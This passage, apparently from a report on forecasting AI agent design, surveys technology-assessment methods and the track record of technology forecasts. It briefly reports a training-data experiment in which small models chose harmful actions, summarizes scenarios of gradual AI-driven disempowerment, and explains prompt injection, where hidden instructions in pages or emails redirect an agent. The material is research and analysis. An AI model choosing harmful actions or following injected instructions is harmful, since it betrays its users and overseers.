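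There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to today's agents. The models were far smaller than commercial ones and could not use tools, so the researchers measured which action a model picked from a list, not what it would do if it could act. A model choosing at random between the two options in each scenario would have picked the bad one half the time, so the rates of 45% and 51% may reflect random choice more than a preference for bad actions. The researchers also trained each model only once, and they left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies use heavily.

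Another objection is that the models read invented stories and reports about particular decisions, not forecasts. These documents totaled about 11 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while one analyst's prediction would be a tiny part of any training set. Removing most discussion of AI reduced bad choices, but the filter removed neutral descriptions as well as warnings, so this result can't show how much of the harm came from the warnings.

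Adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than removing text about AI, and many of those examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. The results are therefore not a reason to stop writing about the dangers of AI. Developers can also add the examples late. After the further training, without the special instruction, a model trained on them only in the last 1% of its earlier training made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one trained on them throughout. Adding the examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

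Warnings also make the behaviour less likely, because they lead developers to look for it and train against it. A forecast that AI agents will deceive their users could therefore raise the chance of deception slightly through the training data and lower it much more through developers' responses, but nobody has measured the combined effect.

### Forecasting for readers who will react

A forecaster can often avoid the problem by publishing a conditional forecast. In the example where no accurate forecast exists, the analyst could write that if the law allows shopping agents to buy without asking, 80% will do so, and otherwise 20% will. Legislators might still pass a law in response, but that would not make the forecast wrong. Conditional forecasts work less well when the reaction comes from thousands of retailers watching one another, because there is no single event to condition the forecast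 on.

When a forecast is likely to change what people build, the forecaster can state the expected reaction. An analyst might write that 20% of retailers would adopt a payment format if everyone expected it to fail, but that about 50% will adopt it once they have read the forecast. Readers can then see how much of the prediction depends on their own behaviour. If either of two forecasts would come true if published, the analyst should say so and explain why one seems more likely.

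Forecasters who want to test their judgement can also keep a forecast sealed until the outcome is known. The Metaculus users who predicted Americans' opinions about sentient AI could not have influenced the results, because the Sentience Institute had already collected the answers. However, a sealed forecast can't help someone who has to choose a design now.

Some people would rather influence the outcome than predict it, and they can say so openly. Johnson and Noorman did this when they told engineers to decide early who would be responsible for an agent. Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, curated by a team called Hyperstition, in some of their experiments. It makes sense to judge such work by whether it has a good effect rather than by how accurately it predicts the future. It is dangerous to present a goal as a neutral forecast, especially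 when the forecaster will profit if people believe it.

Most forecasters have too few readers to worry about changing what people build. The effect is likely to be large only when the readers control the design, still have time to change it and care what others will do. A handful of companies and standards bodies meet these conditions for AI agents. When one of them predicts what its own product will do, it is mostly announcing a plan. For example, Stripe's wallet now lets agents spend within set limits, as the company said it would, but this is evidence of Stripe's control over the wallet rather than its forecasting skill.

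## How is a forecast of this kind made?

Researchers have several established methods for thinking ahead about a technology. Most help people choose a design while they can still change it, and none normally produces a probability. But a forecaster can use them to find the groups, problems and possible designs that a probability should depend on.

### Bringing the interested parties together

Constructive technology assessment dates from the 1980s and developed mainly in the Netherlands and Denmark. In *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, Schot and Rip describe it as a shift from assessing a technology's impacts to broadening the design process, mostly by bringing new people into the discussion early. They reason that producers, users, governments and unions all try to produce or avoid particular effects while a technology is taking shape, so it makes little sense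 to wait for the finished product.

The analyst tries to get two groups with different views of a technology into one room, where they can question each other. People who promote the technology tend to see society as a series of obstacles and to dismiss critics as misguided. Regulators, insurers and customers see the technology as one option among several, and give more weight to its costs and risks.

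*Anticipating Market Introduction of Nanotechnology-Enabled Drug Delivery Systems* (Te Kulve, 2014) describes a Dutch workshop about tiny carriers that release a drug only where the body needs it. Te Kulve prepared by reading reports, interviewing experts and attending conferences, and found that each company was reluctant to commit before the others did. A week before the workshop, the participants received a short analysis, a list of strategic dilemmas and three scenarios. In one scenario, a cautious research group improves carriers that doctors already know, while a more ambitious group tries to combine diagnosis with treatment and eventually disbands. The participants then talked for half a day under a rule that let them use what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

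The workshop participants did not agree on a strategy, but they kept returning to one problem, the lack of clinical evidence that the carriers worked. One participant, who worked for a company that supplied delivery systems, had thought of safety testing as his customers' concern. He later told Te Kulve that understanding the tests helped him judge his own sales forecasts, because delays for his customers would mean fewer orders for his company.

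No clinicians or large pharmaceutical companies came to the workshop, although two trade associations had helped to organise it. The companies gave nanotechnology a low priority and did not want to discuss their research. Te Kulve reasonably counts their absence as evidence that coordination would be difficult. Because they were absent, the other participants also had to guess what the most powerful companies would do. A workshop on shopping agents would have the same weakness if Amazon and the card companies stayed away.

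Van Merkerk (2008) added a step in which the analyst works with individual scenarios, after the participants are informed and before they meet. Forecasters have good reason to copy this step, because if people state their expectations separately, the analyst can find out how much they disagree before a confident speaker sways them.

### Writing a history of the future

A workshop may use a separate method to produce its scenarios. In *Socio-Technical Scenarios as a tool for Transition Policy* (2002), Elzen, Geels and two colleagues criticized most forecasts for extending past trends, studying each technology separately and assuming that customers with fixed tastes would choose by price and performance. They wanted scenarios in which laws, habits and technologies change one another.

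The writer of such a scenario starts by describing the present on three levels. The landscape is the broadest and includes influences on many industries, such as climate policy. The regime, below it, is the established combination of technology, rules, infrastructure and habits in one sector, such as road transport. Niches are the places where people develop alternatives that cannot yet compete. The writer then builds a story from patterns that historians have observed. Two technologies may merge, as electric and petrol engines did in the hybrid car. An established industry may improve its product in response to a threat, as builders of sailing ships did when steamships appeared.

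Shopping agents might follow the same patterns. A large retailer could respond to outside agents by improving its own, much as the shipbuilders improved their sails. Companies could also combine two designs, so that a customer approves a budget and an automated check looks for suspicious purchases within it. A forecaster who considered only the designs on sale today might miss both possibilities.

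Elzen and colleagues write their scenarios in the past tense, as histories of the future, partly so that readers will concentrate on whether the story is plausible instead of objecting that something else might happen. But that objection is correct, and a forecaster needs to consider it. If a story has five steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only a 33% chance of coming true. Adding a sixth step would make the story more detailed but less likely. Hofman and Elzen, in *Exploring system innovation in the electricity system through sociotechnical scenarios*, say that such scenarios are not predictions and recommend them for designing policies that would work in several futures.

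Anticipatory governance is a broader programme that includes scenarios. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) defends it by arguing, much as Collingridge did, that nobody can predict a technology's results, but it may be too late to change them once they appear. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) therefore defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies while they are still manageable. People build this capacity through foresight, public engagement, and integration, in which social scientists and engineers work together. The aim is for society to be better prepared for whichever future arrives.

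Guston developed the idea around nanotechnology and answers critics who said that nanotechnology was too vague to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that scholars who worked closely with scientists would come to share their overconfidence. All three criticisms also apply to AI agents. Companies don't agree on what an agent is, and few Americans think of agents when they think of AI. Public meetings held now might therefore reveal little about what people will want once they have used agents for a few years.

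### Asking experts

A quicker method is to ask many experts a question about the future and count their answers. For *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), Pew Research Center and Elon University canvassed experts on whether, by 2035, designers will make AI systems that let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that matter in their lives. They invited more than 10,000 people between June and August 2022, and 540 responded. Of these, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

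The percentages are a poor guide to the future. Pew Research Center warns that the respondents chose to take part and don't represent any larger population. Invited experts could also pass the link on to others. Among those who gave their main field, 37% were professors or teachers and only 7% developed or administered technology. The canvass ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 44% "hope or expect" to see designs that keep people in control, according to the account of the canvass's methods, so some of them may have reported a wish rather than a prediction.

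The question was also ambiguous. Stephen Downes, a respondent from Canada's National Research Council, noted in his own *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) that the question could mean whether controllable technology is possible, whether any will exist, or whether most technology will be controllable. He thought controllable technology would exist but people might not use it. Even a clear yes-or-no question would not have produced a probability, because if all 540 respondents had thought there was a 45% chance of human control, they should all have answered no.

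The respondents' reasons are more useful because each identifies a group and something it wants, which a forecaster can check. Those who answered no said that powerful companies and governments have little incentive to give people control, that people prefer convenience, and that the systems are too complicated for most users to direct. Those who answered yes expected regulation, or thought companies would protect users' control because customers would demand it.

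Barrett Caldwell, an industrial engineer at Purdue University, made one of the most specific predictions Pew Research Center published. He expected designers to offer people control, but thought most people would keep the default settings unless changing them was easy and cheap. Anthropic later found that new users of its programming agent mostly kept the default of approving each action, while experienced users turned it off more often. This partly supports his prediction and suggests that defaults matter most for people who have just started using a product.

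### How far ahead can anyone sensibly look?

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar proposes a way to think ahead without predicting the whole outcome. He accepts that futurists have a poor record and criticises people who infer a technology's effects from its properties alone, such as writers who assumed that the internet would trap people in echo chambers because it could.

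Lazar limits himself to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and institutions. The analyst imagines a plausible extension of today's systems and places it in a society with roughly today's laws, markets and customs. The analyst then looks for features of the system that would make particular good or bad outcomes more likely in that setting, which produces a list of hazards and opportunities. If both the technology and society could vary freely, almost nothing would constrain the speculation, and nobody can improve the design of a purely hypothetical system.

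Lazar's main example is AI agents. They might stall for years because impressive demonstrations don't become reliable products, they might come to use a computer as well as a competent person, or they might far surpass people. Lazar thinks researchers can study the effects of each possibility without deciding which is most likely. Agents extend what the people and companies behind them can do, and a few large platform companies already have a lot of power over their users. He therefore expects agents to push towards further concentration of power. Designers and regulators can work against this hazard, and he does not claim that the platforms are bound to win.

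Lazar recommends this kind of work when a technology is improving fast, research may quickly reach the public, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can still influence them. He credits it with one success. Researchers warned early that automated decisions could discriminate against minorities, and the harm has been smaller than readers of their work might have feared. The warnings may well have helped, but the fears may also have been exaggerated. To rule that out, one would have to compare systems whose makers heeded the warnings with systems whose makers did not.

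Holding institutions fixed works less well for forecasting the designs of AI systems, because institutions help determine those designs and can change quickly. Within eight months of the essay's publication, California had passed an AI liability law and Anthropic had handed MCP to a foundation. A forecaster can still start with fixed institutions and then change them one at a time.

It is unclear whether the method works for transformative AI. Lazar uses the term for systems that would rapidly change almost every part of society and have abilities whose effects are hard to foresee in detail. He compares predicting the results of unlimited scientific progress to predicting what someone would do with infinite wishes from a genie. If transformative AI is beyond what we can foresee, he thinks it is probably better to wait for evidence than to speculate.

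Lazar suspects that advanced AI lies within the forecast's horizon, though he acknowledges that reasonable experts disagree. He sees a real chance that it will arrive within a decade. If it does, he expects today's leading companies to build it, its basic design to resemble that of current systems, and society to be much as it is now at that point. The last assumption is the weakest, because by his definition the technology would soon transform that society. He partly allows for this by preferring to trace how each change would lead to the next rather than describe life ten years later.

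### What do gradual scenarios leave out?

Some researchers describe a whole outcome. In 2025 Atoosa Kasirzadeh and, separately, Jan Kulveit and colleagues published scenarios in which AI leads to catastrophe gradually, without a sudden takeover. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both give too small a role to the people who would resist.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, several harms accumulate, none of them catastrophic alone. They include manipulation by AI assistants, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights. Each harm leaves society less able to cope with the next, until it collapses. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss of human influence. AI replaces people as workers and as decision-makers, produces more and more of the culture, and eventually runs the state. Institutions then gradually stop serving human interests.

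Jedlička credits these scenarios with covering the economy, culture and politics, which many accounts of AI risk ignore. Another strength is that they explain why people might fail to react, since no single step need look like an emergency. The scenarios could also include people losing the means to resist as AI replaces them, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers.

Jedlička's main complaint is that the feedback in these scenarios runs in one direction. Each harm makes the next one worse, and hardly anything pushes back. He thinks their authors neglect five kinds of social mechanism:

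- **Interpretation.** People respond to what they believe AI is doing. If the public blames AI for layoffs, the political effect may be the same whether or not AI caused them.
- **Mobilisation and countermobilisation.** People who feel threatened organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did in 2023 when they demanded rules on AI. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals".
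- **Path dependence and lock-in.** One of Jedlička's examples is the act of Parliament that settled a long dispute over the width of Britain's railway tracks in 1846.
- **Differences between political systems.** The United States, the European Union and China regulate AI differently, so it will probably spread at different speeds and in different ways. A uniform decline across the world is therefore less likely.
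- **Attachment and reactance.** Some people will bond with AI systems and defend them. Others will feel that AI threatens their freedom and try to win it back, a response that psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička introduces "foundational imprints" as part of his account of path dependence. These are early technical and political choices that have lasting effects on how later models behave. His examples include the choice of training text and the rules about whose instructions a model should follow. He also cites tests in which some Chinese models refused to answer politically sensitive questions, and Elon Musk's promotion of the chatbot Grok as "anti-woke".

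This idea is useful for forecasting designs because researchers could check it by comparing successive versions of a model. The evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, text from early in training still affected small models' choices after further training. But AI companies have substantially revised their written rules for how models should behave, so those rules may have a weaker lasting effect than the training text.

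Jedlička's other new concept is the "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a threshold, such as an explosion in machine intelligence, after which everything changes. The social singularity could come first and even prevent the technology from arriving, which would make the prediction of a technological singularity self-defeating. Protest or slow regulation qualifies only if it is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI.

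By that standard, the 2026 calls to slow AI development were not yet a social singularity, because none had become binding. But the standard is hard to use in advance, because Jedlička sets no measurable threshold and an observer can tell that a response was strong enough only after it has redirected AI.

The mechanisms can also have opposite effects, as when attachment helps AI spread and reactance hinders it, so together they could explain either result. Jedlička says the timing of a social upheaval is hard to predict, and events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupts them. He also admits that he has not turned his mechanisms into a systematic procedure for writing scenarios, and he leaves it to later researchers to specify when each mechanism becomes decisive.

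Jedlička's history shows that people often resist disruptive technology, but not that they usually win. By his own account, the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues do briefly consider a revolution, and they expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that society will move smoothly towards disempowerment, but his argument doesn't establish how much less likely disempowerment is. Forecasters can still use his criticism by asking who would object to a given trend and what those people could do about it.

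### A forecast from start to finish

A forecaster first has to turn the question into a test. For example, the question might be whether leading agents will, by the end of 2028, take irreversible actions without asking by default. To test this, on 31 December 2028 a tester could open an American account with each of the five most used general-purpose agents and keep the default settings. The tester asks each agent to buy a non-refundable ticket for under $50, email a business and permanently delete a file, but doesn't say whether to check first. An agent passes if it completes at least two of these tasks without asking the tester to approve the final step. The answer to the question is yes if at least three of the five agents pass.

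These details can matter as much as any estimate. An agent might make users approve a monthly budget when they sign up, then buy whatever fits within it. Here that counts as acting without asking, because the user never saw the particular purchase. Under the opposite rule, the same product would count against the forecast.

The next step is to list the relevant social groups, the problem each one sees, and what each group can do about it. Some of these come from the expert canvass and others from news about current products.

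| Group | Problem it sees | Design it would probably favour | Source of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of agents | Questions annoy customers, but mistakes bring lawsuits | Automated checks, with a question only when a check fails | They set the default |
| Card companies and banks | Customers disown purchases | Limits set in advance and a signed record | They can refuse a payment or charge the agent's maker for it |
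| Retailers | Returned goods and visitors they can't identify | Proof that a customer wanted the purchase | They can block agents |
| Individual users | Tedious questions and expensive mistakes | Questions only about costly actions | They can change settings or switch products |
| Large business customers | Security and liability | Rules set by their own administrators | They can negotiate terms |
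| People who receive agents' messages | Errors and unwanted contact | A human check before sending | They can complain |
| Legislators and consumer groups | Harm to the public | A confirmation that the maker can't switch off | They can pass laws or campaign for them |

The candidate designs follow from the table. An agent could ask before every irreversible action, work within limits the user approved earlier, or ask only when an automated check finds something suspicious. Designers could also make the action reversible, for example by holding an email for ten minutes so the user can cancel it. That would satisfy many people who now want a confirmation screen. The forecaster would have to decide in advance whether a delayed email counts as irreversible.

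The makers have the most direct power, particularly if Caldwell is right that most people keep the defaults. Card companies can change the makers' incentives by charging them for purchases that customers disown. People who receive agents' messages have the least influence, because they aren't customers of the company that made the agent. Legislators act slowly, but a law would bind all the competitors and remove the commercial reason to drop confirmations.

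The forecaster should also decide what would count as a sign of closure, such as several rivals adopting the same default within a few months, or payment companies agreeing on what proves that a customer approved a purchase. In late 2026, programming agents were moving away from requiring approval for every action, but shopping agents still differed.

The last step is to combine the estimates. Suppose there is a 30% chance that American law will require confirmation of irreversible actions by the end of 2028. Legislators still have time, as California showed with its law on AI liability. If such a law exists, suppose there is still a 10% chance that the forecast comes true, because the law might cover only some states or only purchases. Without a law, suppose the chance is 60%, since competition favours fewer questions but the makers still fear expensive mistakes. All three numbers are illustrative.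 The overall chance is then:

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.03 + 0.42 = 0.45, or 45%.

To find out which estimate matters most, the forecaster can raise each one by ten percentage points and leave the others alone.

| Estimate | Original value | Raised to | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that agents act without asking if there is a law | 10% | 20% | 48% |
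| Chance that agents act without asking if there is no law | 60% | 70% | 52% |

The estimate for a future without a law has the largest effect on the overall forecast, because that future is the likelier one, so it deserves the most research. The forecaster can improve it by dividing it further. Suppose there is an even chance that card companies will accept a budget approved in advance as proof that the customer authorised a purchase. Without a law, the chance of agents acting without asking might be 80% if the companies accept it and 40% if they refuse. The average is still 60%, but the forecaster now knows to watch for the companies' decision. If the chance of a law stayed the same, acceptance would raise the overall forecast to 59%, and refusal would lower it to 31%.

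News about the law could move the forecast further. The forecast would fall from 45% to 10% if the law passed, and rise to 60% if it became clear that no such law would take effect in time. So the forecaster should mostly research what companies will do without a law, but revise the forecast at once if one passes.

The table also works only if each estimate can change by itself, which is doubtful. Suppose companies drop confirmations faster than expected, and the forecaster raises the chance without a law from 60% to 70%. More agents would then be acting unasked, some would make expensive mistakes, and the chance of a law might rise from 30% to 40%. The overall forecast would be 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 46%, almost the same as before. A forecaster who changed only the first number would have overlooked this kind of resistance, which Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios.

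## How accurate have such forecasts been?

The worked example relied on several estimates that nobody could look up, such as a 60% chance that agents will act without asking if no law forbids it. How much to trust such estimates depends partly on how accurate past technology forecasts have been. Researchers have scored hundreds of old predictions, but most were about whether a machine would exist by a given year, and very few were about its design or what people would consider it to be.

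### What sociologists expected in 1937

In 1937 the US government published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, which Inouye and Süsskind (1977), in *"Technological Trends and National Policy," 1937*, call the first modern technology assessment. The sociologist William Ogburn directed the work, and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan wrote part of it. It ran to 450,000 words, and President Roosevelt took it with him on a weekend cruise, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*

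Ogburn and Gilfillan based their forecasts on existing inventions. They had estimated that an important invention took 15 to 50 years, and 33 on average, to develop and come into use (Godin 2010, *Innovation Without the Word*). Ogburn therefore thought that most of the inventions that would affect American institutions over the next generation already existed, so a forecaster could watch them mature. He and Gilfillan also looked for inventions whose effects converged. If cars, telephones and radio all made it easier to live outside a city, a forecast that people would move out was safer than one that rested on cars alone.

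Gilfillan added the idea of functionally equivalent inventions, which are different ways to reach the same goal. His example was the problem of flying in fog. Engineers were trying many solutions, so he could expect one to work without knowing which. Radio landing beams and radar later solved much of the problem.

Ogburn's account of social change is nearly the reverse of SCOT's. He thought that a new technology usually changes industry first, industry then changes institutions such as government and the family, and people's beliefs change last. To support this, he listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, which he took as a sign that an invention arrives when a culture is ready for it. But he admitted that costs, business ability, regulation and popular opinion made it hard to know which inventions would succeed. Constructivists later made some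 of these obstacles their main subject.

Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) lists 13 inventions that the government's experts thought "may soon be widely used". By a rough count, eight of them were in wide use in the United States thirty years later, including television, air conditioning, plastics and the mechanical cotton picker. Fax machines took longer, and gasoline made from coal was never widely used there.

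Eight out of 13 overstates the accuracy of the forecasts, because some of these products were already on sale in 1937 and "may soon" sets no deadline. The 13 also don't include nuclear power, antibiotics, the jet engine or the electronic computer. Using his method, Ogburn might have found penicillin, which Alexander Fleming had discovered in 1928, but not the electronic computer, which nobody had yet built.

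The experts also predicted a social effect of the cotton picker, which they said might displace millions of Southern field workers. Machines did replace most hand pickers, mainly after the Second World War. However, none of the 13 entries includes much detail about the form an invention would take. For example, the forecast that television would spread did not indicate whether advertisers would pay for it, as they came to do in the United States, or households would pay through a licence fee, as they did in Britain.

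*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared a much larger set of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and specialists did no better in their own fields than other people. This is discouraging for anyone who forecasts social responses, though effects such as crime or unemployment have many causes besides technology.

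### What counts as a correct forecast?

More recent reviews have used explicit scoring rules. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts judge 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compares forecasts made by different methods and over different periods. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applies much the same procedure to older forecasts about technology, population, the economy and natural resources. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti asked ten civilian US Army scientists to assess published predictions from the 1990s.

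| Review | Forecasts | Rule for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Judges' average rating was at least "a good prediction" that had materialised | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | The event happened near the forecast date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts for ten or more years ahead | The event happened near the forecast date | 37% for technology, 18% for the economy |
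| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by about 2020 | The technology existed, with partial credit | Average score of 0.76 |

Kott and Perconti point out that their score is far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, but most of that gap could come from different scoring rules. Fye and colleagues allowed a margin of 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would appear in 2020, the margin would be 30% of 24 years, or about seven years, so the weapon would have to appear between 2013 and 2027. A weapon that appeared in 2005 would fail this test but get full marks from Kott and Perconti, who required only that it exist by 2020.

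They also scored hedged forecasts as if they were definite. If a writer said that a technology might be available if research went well, Kott and Perconti scored the claim that it would be available. This could have lowered the result. But they acknowledge that they didn't count important technologies the writers had failed to predict.

None of these percentages means much unless we know how hard the predictions were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were. The list ranged from business use of computers to human hibernation for months or years. His conclusion that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident is better supported. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list.

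The reviews agree most about which subjects are easiest to forecast. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar difference. Forecasts about technologies for gathering or handling information scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and other physical equipment scored 0.65. Albright argues that computing power was already rising steadily, and its cost falling, in 1967, so forecasters could extend those trends. Forecasters have no comparable trend to extend for design choices such as whether a shopping agent asks the user before paying.

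Fye and colleagues found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, but that quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Mullins found that 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. The 16% figure comes almost entirely from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

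### How few of these forecasts were about design

Most of the 81 statements that Kott and Perconti scored are about what a system will be able to do. Only two, about mine-resistant vehicles and battlefield computers, predict that something will be widely used. A few describe a design, such as a tank with an unmanned gun and a crew of three in the front of the hull. One predicts a gun that will "automatically acquire a target and automatically fire". A working example would make that forecast correct even if every army required a soldier to approve each shot. The forecast doesn't cover whether armies would require that approval, which is what matters to anyone interested in autonomous agents.

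Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption. They argue that it reflects market conditions as well as a technology's maturity, and that wars and politics decide when armies buy new weapons. Leaving it out is sensible for planning research, but it means that their high score applies only to the part of the future that depends least on negotiation.

A forecast that a technology will exist can be right even when a forecast that it will be widely used is wrong. Mullins notes that a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Kahn and Wiener expected automated grocery and department stores, which the economist John Kay calls technically feasible but unwanted. Some forecasts of adoption have been more accurate. Kott and Perconti cite the TechCast project, which predicts when 30% of potential users in industrialised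 countries will have a technology and reports that its ten-year forecasts are off by about one to three years. But TechCast relies on experts to judge when a technology has reached 30%, and a technology can reach that level in many different forms.

The forecasts that do concern agents are also hard to score. Johnson was right that courts would keep holding people liable, and Gwern was right that people would want agents and not just tools, but neither gave a date.

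### Can social scientists beat a simple rule?

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) reports the most direct test of whether social scientists can predict social change. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, gave teams several years of data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the main American parties, and racial and gender bias. The teams then predicted monthly values for the next year. Eighty-six teams took part in the first tournament, which began in spring 2020, and 120 in the second, six months later.

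The researchers compared the teams' forecasts with those of three simple rules. One predicted the historical average, another extended a straight line through past data, and the third, a random walk, predicted that each month would resemble the one before. On average the social scientists were no more accurate than these rules or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams forecast more accurately if they had expertise in the subject, included people from several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data.

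The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, a year is a short time for most social theories, and no one had to predict how groups would negotiate over a product. Still, the comparison suggests judging forecasts about agents by whether they beat the prediction that nothing will change. That prediction would have been right from 2021 to 2024 about Americans' belief that sentient AI is possible, but wrong by August 2026 about whether Claude Code would keep asking users to approve every action. A sociological forecast is worth the effort if it can identify beforehand the cases where something will change.

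More data may not help much in predicting individual outcomes. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik and his colleagues gave researchers thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. They asked the researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

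*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams submitted valid entries, many using machine learning. The researchers scored the entries with a measure that equals 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four life outcomes. They were only slightly better than a standard statistical model with four variables.

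The result suggests that a longer table of groups and problems may not be enough to predict what one particular firm will do, although companies differ from families and the makers of agents announce many of their plans. Forecasts about what most leading firms will do are probably more reliable, because the peculiarities of individual firms partly cancel out.

### The record on AI

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the risks of several catastrophes and answered shorter-term questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the questions whose answers had become known. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad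 in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

Those questions were about capability, but the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, also asks about adoption. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median forecast for the share of adults who would use AI daily for companionship or emotional support in 2030 was 15%, up from 6%. The companionship forecast is close to a forecast of social meaning, but it can't be scored for several years. The result may depend heavily on the survey's wording, as it did when Elon University and Pew Research Center asked about similar behaviour in 2026.

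The existing evidence on public response is thin, since the Metaculus users who predicted Americans' opinions about sentient AI answered only five questions.

AI systems have become good forecasters. They took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the spring of 2025. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* treats the 0.26-point gap as a statistical tie. These contests use questions that resolve within months, so they don't show whether AI can predict which design will prevail several years from now. But a forecaster could now ask AI systems to forecast the answers to hundreds of small design questions every month, which would build up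 the track record that is missing.

### Can anyone predict a new idea?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought there was a logical limit to such forecasts. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover, because anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

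Alasdair MacIntyre argues in *After Virtue* (1981) that predicting a radically new concept makes no sense. He imagines a Stone Age conversation in which someone predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years, and a listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the speaker has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and has thereby invented the wheel.

However, the speaker could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, without saying how it would work. Gilfillan took this approach when he predicted that aircraft would be able to land in fog. The speaker could also have foreseen some social consequences, such as more trade between villages, because these depend on easier transport and not on the spokes.

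Prompt injection, an attack on AI agents, illustrates what forecasters can and cannot predict. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads the text may follow them. The name dates from 2022, and in 2010 hardly anyone could have described the attack in detail, because no widely used system took instructions in ordinary language from the same text it was reading. But attackers had long sent unauthorized commands to databases by typing them into online forms. A security expert could have predicted that people would try something similar with agents, and that developers would have to restrict what an agent could do after reading a stranger's text. The expert probably could not have predicted that a second AI model would check the first one's actions.

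Popper accepted that social scientists could make conditional predictions, such as what the makers of AI agents will do if card companies charge them for disputed purchases. His argument is a more serious problem for the list of candidate designs. In a two-year forecast, most of the disputed options already have names, such as confirmation screens, spending caps and automated checks. But the design that wins over twenty years may depend on a concept that nobody has yet, and a forecaster who divides 100% among the known designs will be overconfident. The forecaster can reserve some probability for "none of these", though how much is hard to judge.

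### When AI systems do the designing

Human designers did most of the work on the technologies in these reviews, but AI systems now do part of that work for AI. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Neither study tested whether AI can decide what customers or regulators will accept, but both suggest that past rates of technical change are a poor guide to future ones.

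METR also estimated that the length of task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly a hundredfold in two years. The best public models could already handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so by late 2028 they would handle tasks of about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, but if it does, many of today's arguments about when an agent should ask for approval will be about products that few people still use.

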